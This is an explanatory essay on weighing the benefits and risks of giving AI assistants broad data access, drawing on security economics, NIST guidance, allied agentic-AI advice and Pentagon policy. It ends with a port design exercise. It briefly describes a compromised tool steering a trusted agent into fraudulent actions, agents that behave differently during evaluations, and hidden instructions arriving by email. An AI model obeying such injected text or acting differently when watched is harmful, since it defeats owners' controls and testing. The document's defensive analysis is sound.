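Some losses can't be reversed, but the model treats every loss as one that later gains can offset. An owner who withholds a dataset can connect it later, but can't make it secret again once a thief has copied it. This is a reason to start with less access than the model supports, especially while the owner is still learning how the system fails.

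Another assumption of the model is that the owner bears all the harm. Suppose that 40 of the 60 falls on other people, such as the relatives named in a security clearance file. At a 2% chance of a compromise, the joint system is worth 27 to its owner and −9 to everyone combined. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes the general point that a firm can rationally spend too little on security because attacks on it also harm others. Fines could make the owner pay the full 60, but the people in the files still wouldn't have agreed to the risk.

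The joint system is worth having if its annual chance of compromise is 1%, but not if it is 2%, and a good record does little to show which figure is right. An owner who at first thinks the two equally likely, and then sees ten years without a compromise, should still put the chance that the true figure is 2% at about 47%. Testers who attack the system hundreds of times can learn more in a week, but only about the attacks they think of.

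Learning the true figure is worth a lot. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, the joint system is worth 4.5 a year on average and the independent halves are worth about 8. If the owner starts with the halves and learns the true figure through testing, they can join the halves if that is safe and keep them separate otherwise, which raises the average to about 13.

The model probably understates the loss from refusing access. Every lost connection in it is worth 1, but the 9/11 Commission's finding about unshared intelligence suggests that one connection can occasionally be worth more than all the rest. Suppose one pair is worth 100 and nobody knows which. Even at a 2% chance of a compromise, the joint system is then worth 90. The halves are worth about 52, because the valuable pair has only a 44% chance of ending up inside one of them. A missed connection also produces no breach report,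 so an organisation can miss valuable connections for years without noticing.

### How much to spend on protection

An owner can also grant the access and spend more on guarding it. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend. Let $v$ be the probability that an attack succeeds without extra security, and let $L$ now be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. If the firm spends $z$, the probability of success falls to $S(z,v)$, and the firm's net gain is

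$$[v - S(z,v)]L - z.$$

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

In one of their examples, $L$ is $400,000, any attack would succeed, and the first $100,000 of security halves the chance of success. This cuts the expected loss by $200,000. Another dollar of security would save slightly less than a dollar, so the firm should stop at $100,000, which is 25% of the original expected loss.

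Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of $S$, the best amount to spend never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In one of the families, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds more generally. Other researchers later showed that relaxing one of the model's conditions can raise the best amount up to 100% of the expected loss.

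The 37% limit is a poor guide to catastrophic losses, as Gordon and Loeb recognised. They excluded such losses, along with the protection of national and public assets, because they assumed a risk-neutral firm, which considers only the expected value of a loss. A certain loss of $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected value, so the rule would limit spending to prevent either to about $368,000, even though most firms could survive losing $1 million but would go bankrupt if they lost $1 billion.

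Gordon and Loeb also didn't model a single investment that protects several sets of information with related risks, which is usually what protecting an AI system that reads many sources involves. They took the size of the loss as given, but someone deciding how much access to grant can change it. When protection costs more than it saves, the firm in their model does nothing, whereas the owner of an AI system can disconnect the source.

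Counting harm to outsiders raises the limit on security spending but doesn't remove these problems. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) found that the best level of spending for society exceeds the best level for the firm by at most 37% of the expected loss to others. If a firm expects to lose $1 million and outsiders expect to lose $4 million, the limit rises from about $368,000 to $1.84 million.

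### Raising a system's impact level

Special Publication 800-60 (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008), from the standards institute NIST, explains how American federal agencies judge how much harm a system could do. An agency rates each type of information for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rating is low if a failure would do limited harm, moderate if the harm would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The system's rating on each of the three measures is the highest rating of any information it holds, which NIST calls the high water mark.

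One of NIST's examples is a control system that distributes power to a military base. Its sensor data is rated high for integrity and availability, and its office records are rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system as a whole therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for the other two. Its managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because disclosing how the system works could do more harm than the separate ratings reflect.

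Under a high water mark, a system that holds ten moderate sources gets the same rating as a system that holds one. NIST's aggregation rule is meant to correct this. It applies when a large amount of one type of information reveals a pattern, and also to compilation, when several harmless types reveal one together. If a review finds that the combination is more sensitive than its parts, the system's level "may need to be adjusted" upward, and NIST suggests recording the reason. An agency could therefore rate the assistant in Garrett Lee's readiness example high even if each of its four datasets rated moderate.

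For agents, NIST's advice on connected systems may matter more. An agency rating one system has to consider the sensitivity of any others it could give access to, even indirectly. An assistant that stores almost nothing but can access the payroll system should not get a low rating just because its own files aren't sensitive.

The rule still leaves most of the decision to the agency. NIST doesn't specify how many sources should raise the rating or how to find sensitive combinations. The scale stops at high, so an assistant that joins ten high-rated systems gets the same rating as any one of them. A higher rating leads to stricter security controls, but it doesn't settle whether the agency should connect the systems at all.

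The 2024 working draft of NIST's revised *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* keeps aggregation on the list of factors but adds no formula. It gives a good example of why counting records isn't enough. Three lists contain the same kinds of details (names, addresses and phone numbers), but one covers newsletter subscribers, another covers people who have applied for retirement benefits, and the third covers undercover police officers.

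NIST's guidance applies to national security systems only with special approval. These systems follow the Committee on National Security Systems' *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), which sets minimum standards that agencies can add to.

### Weighing each case

Officials and security agencies disagree about how to use judgements like these. One position, which CISA and its partner agencies take in their industrial guidance, is to weigh each case separately. They advise plant owners to check whether an established tool would do the job before considering AI, and then to compare performance, cost, complexity and safety. They also advise owners to consider whether their staff could maintain the system.

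The best argument for this position is that the stakes vary widely. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German that perhaps 100 or 200 people in the intelligence community care deeply about the problem of an AI that has access to too much information, while "millions and millions" of business people will face it with lower stakes. A rule strict enough to protect the names of secret agents would heavily burden those businesses with little benefit to security.

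A series of sensible decisions can lead to broad access that nobody chose. In the ten-compartment model, if everyone assumes the chance of a compromise stays at 1%, adding a source to a system that already has $k$ gains the owner $0.4k$, so every request passes, and later requests pass more easily than earlier ones. The people who make the estimates often also want the connection.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a fictional case of this kind. An organisation gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent, which lets them change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

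### Capping the worst single loss

The Australian agency wrote that guidance with five others from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies come close to a second position, that organisations should limit the worst single loss whatever the benefit. They advise organisations never to give AI agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices mature, they advise putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

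An owner can set a cap by listing what a system can reach, without having to know how likely next year's attackers are to succeed, since nobody can measure that. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, which makes test results a weak basis for estimating the risk. Even a 1% chance of a loss each year becomes a 39% chance over 50 years, and if the loss ends the organisation, it can't be earned back later.

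Someone still has to choose the cap, and choosing it well requires the same weighing that the cap was supposed to avoid. The six agencies don't define "broad" or say how large a loss is acceptable. The 1,500 MW threshold for power plants shows that a number can influence how owners build, but sensitive conclusions are much harder to add up than megawatts. A cap also helps little when refusing access could be catastrophic too, as it might be for an agency trying to prevent an attack.

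The US government hasn't followed this advice consistently. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, helped write it in May 2026, the same month the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on classified networks. Those agreements don't necessarily give any agent broad access, but work on classified military networks is hard to describe as low-risk and non-sensitive.

### Keeping up with rivals

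The Pentagon's leaders hold a third position, that the US should grant broad access because its rivals will. In a January strategy memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment usually means that an AI system does what its owners intend, though Hegseth doesn't define the word in the memo.

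Hegseth authorized the department's AI office to release any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses the office's request for data must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. He also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. In a speech that month, covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated barriers to data sharing as "operational risks".

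The argument is stronger than its slogans suggest. Losing a war may be worse and harder to reverse than losing a database, so a fair comparison has to include the danger of moving slowly. The seven-day rule also corrects the bias against sharing that the 9/11 Commission found, because refusing to share now has consequences for those who refuse.

But a race doesn't justify every connection. In the model, when the larger prize raises the joint system's chance of a compromise to 2%, joining is worth 17 less than splitting. To justify joining, the extra 25 connections would have to provide a military advantage worth more than 17. Many of the benefits officials describe, such as faster paperwork, don't require those connections. A rival is also the most likely thief, and one theft from a broad system could give the rival much of the advantage the system was built to secure.

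Both sides can also end up worse off by following this argument. Suppose that granting broad access adds a risk equivalent to a loss of 6 for each of two rivals, and that a side which has it alone gains 10 at the other's expense. Each side does better by granting access, whatever the other does. But if both grant it, the advantages cancel out and each is 6 worse off than if neither had. Neither can safely stop alone, which is a reason to seek agreements that both sides can check.

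Hegseth wants vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. This may improve security, since newer models are often harder to trick, but it leaves little time to test what a model does with the department's particular mix of data.

The positions are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. An owner can refuse any connection that risks one of the few losses nobody could repair, then weigh the rest one at a time. Any competitive advantage should count as a benefit of the particular connection that provides it.

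### Questions for a designer

Suppose a container port wants an AI assistant to shorten truck visits, which now average 60 minutes. Its managers propose to let the assistant read truck bookings, ship schedules, a map of the yard, cargo lists, the guards' rota and a public inbox. They also want it to operate the cranes. The port handles 1,000 trucks a day on 300 days a year and values each minute saved at €1 per truck, so cutting the average visit by one minute is worth €300,000 a year. The designer could work through these questions in order:

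1. What is the task, and would a simpler tool do it? Ordinary scheduling software would cut the average visit to 50 minutes, and the full AI system would cut it to 42. The AI's benefit is therefore eight minutes, or €2.4 million a year, and not the 18 minutes in the managers' proposal.

2. What is the worst that one compromise could do? Someone who controlled the cranes could drop a container on a driver. Someone who could read the cargo lists, yard map and rota together would know which container holds phones, where it is and when no guard is nearby.

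3. Which of these losses should the port refuse at any price? A driver's death can't be undone, and the drivers didn't choose the software. The designer lets the assistant suggest crane movements but not command them, and the cranes keep their own safety limits. This costs two of the eight minutes, or €600,000 a year.

4. What does each remaining source add to the benefit and to the loss? The rota saves no time, so the designer removes it. The cargo lists save one minute, because some goods need special handling, but exposing them alongside the yard map could lead to thefts worth €20 million. At a 1% chance of a compromise, the expected loss is €200,000 and the lists are worth connecting. At 2% it is €400,000 and they aren't. The designer can't tell which figure is right, so customs staff mark the containers that need special handling, and the assistant sees only the mark. This saves most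 of the minute without revealing what is inside.

5. Which sources let outsiders influence the system? Anyone can write to the inbox. The designer gives it to a separate assistant that can read nothing else and can pass on only a booking number and a new arrival time, in a fixed format.

6. Would the separate parts fail separately? Both assistants use the same model, so one trick might work on both. The fixed format stops the email assistant from passing on hidden instructions, though a tricked copy could still send false arrival times. The designer also gives the two assistants different credentials and administrators.

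7. What does refusing access cost? Without the cargo lists, the assistant might leave urgent medicines waiting behind furniture. Staff record every case in which they need something the assistant can't see, and the designer reviews the record after three months. If medicines account for most of the cases, customs staff can add a mark for urgent cargo.

8. Can the port take the access back? The assistant starts at one of the port's four gates, and its permissions expire after six months unless a manager renews them. Staff schedule the trucks without it for one shift a month. If a team later asks to connect another source, the designer goes through the questions again for the whole system, including everything it can already reach.
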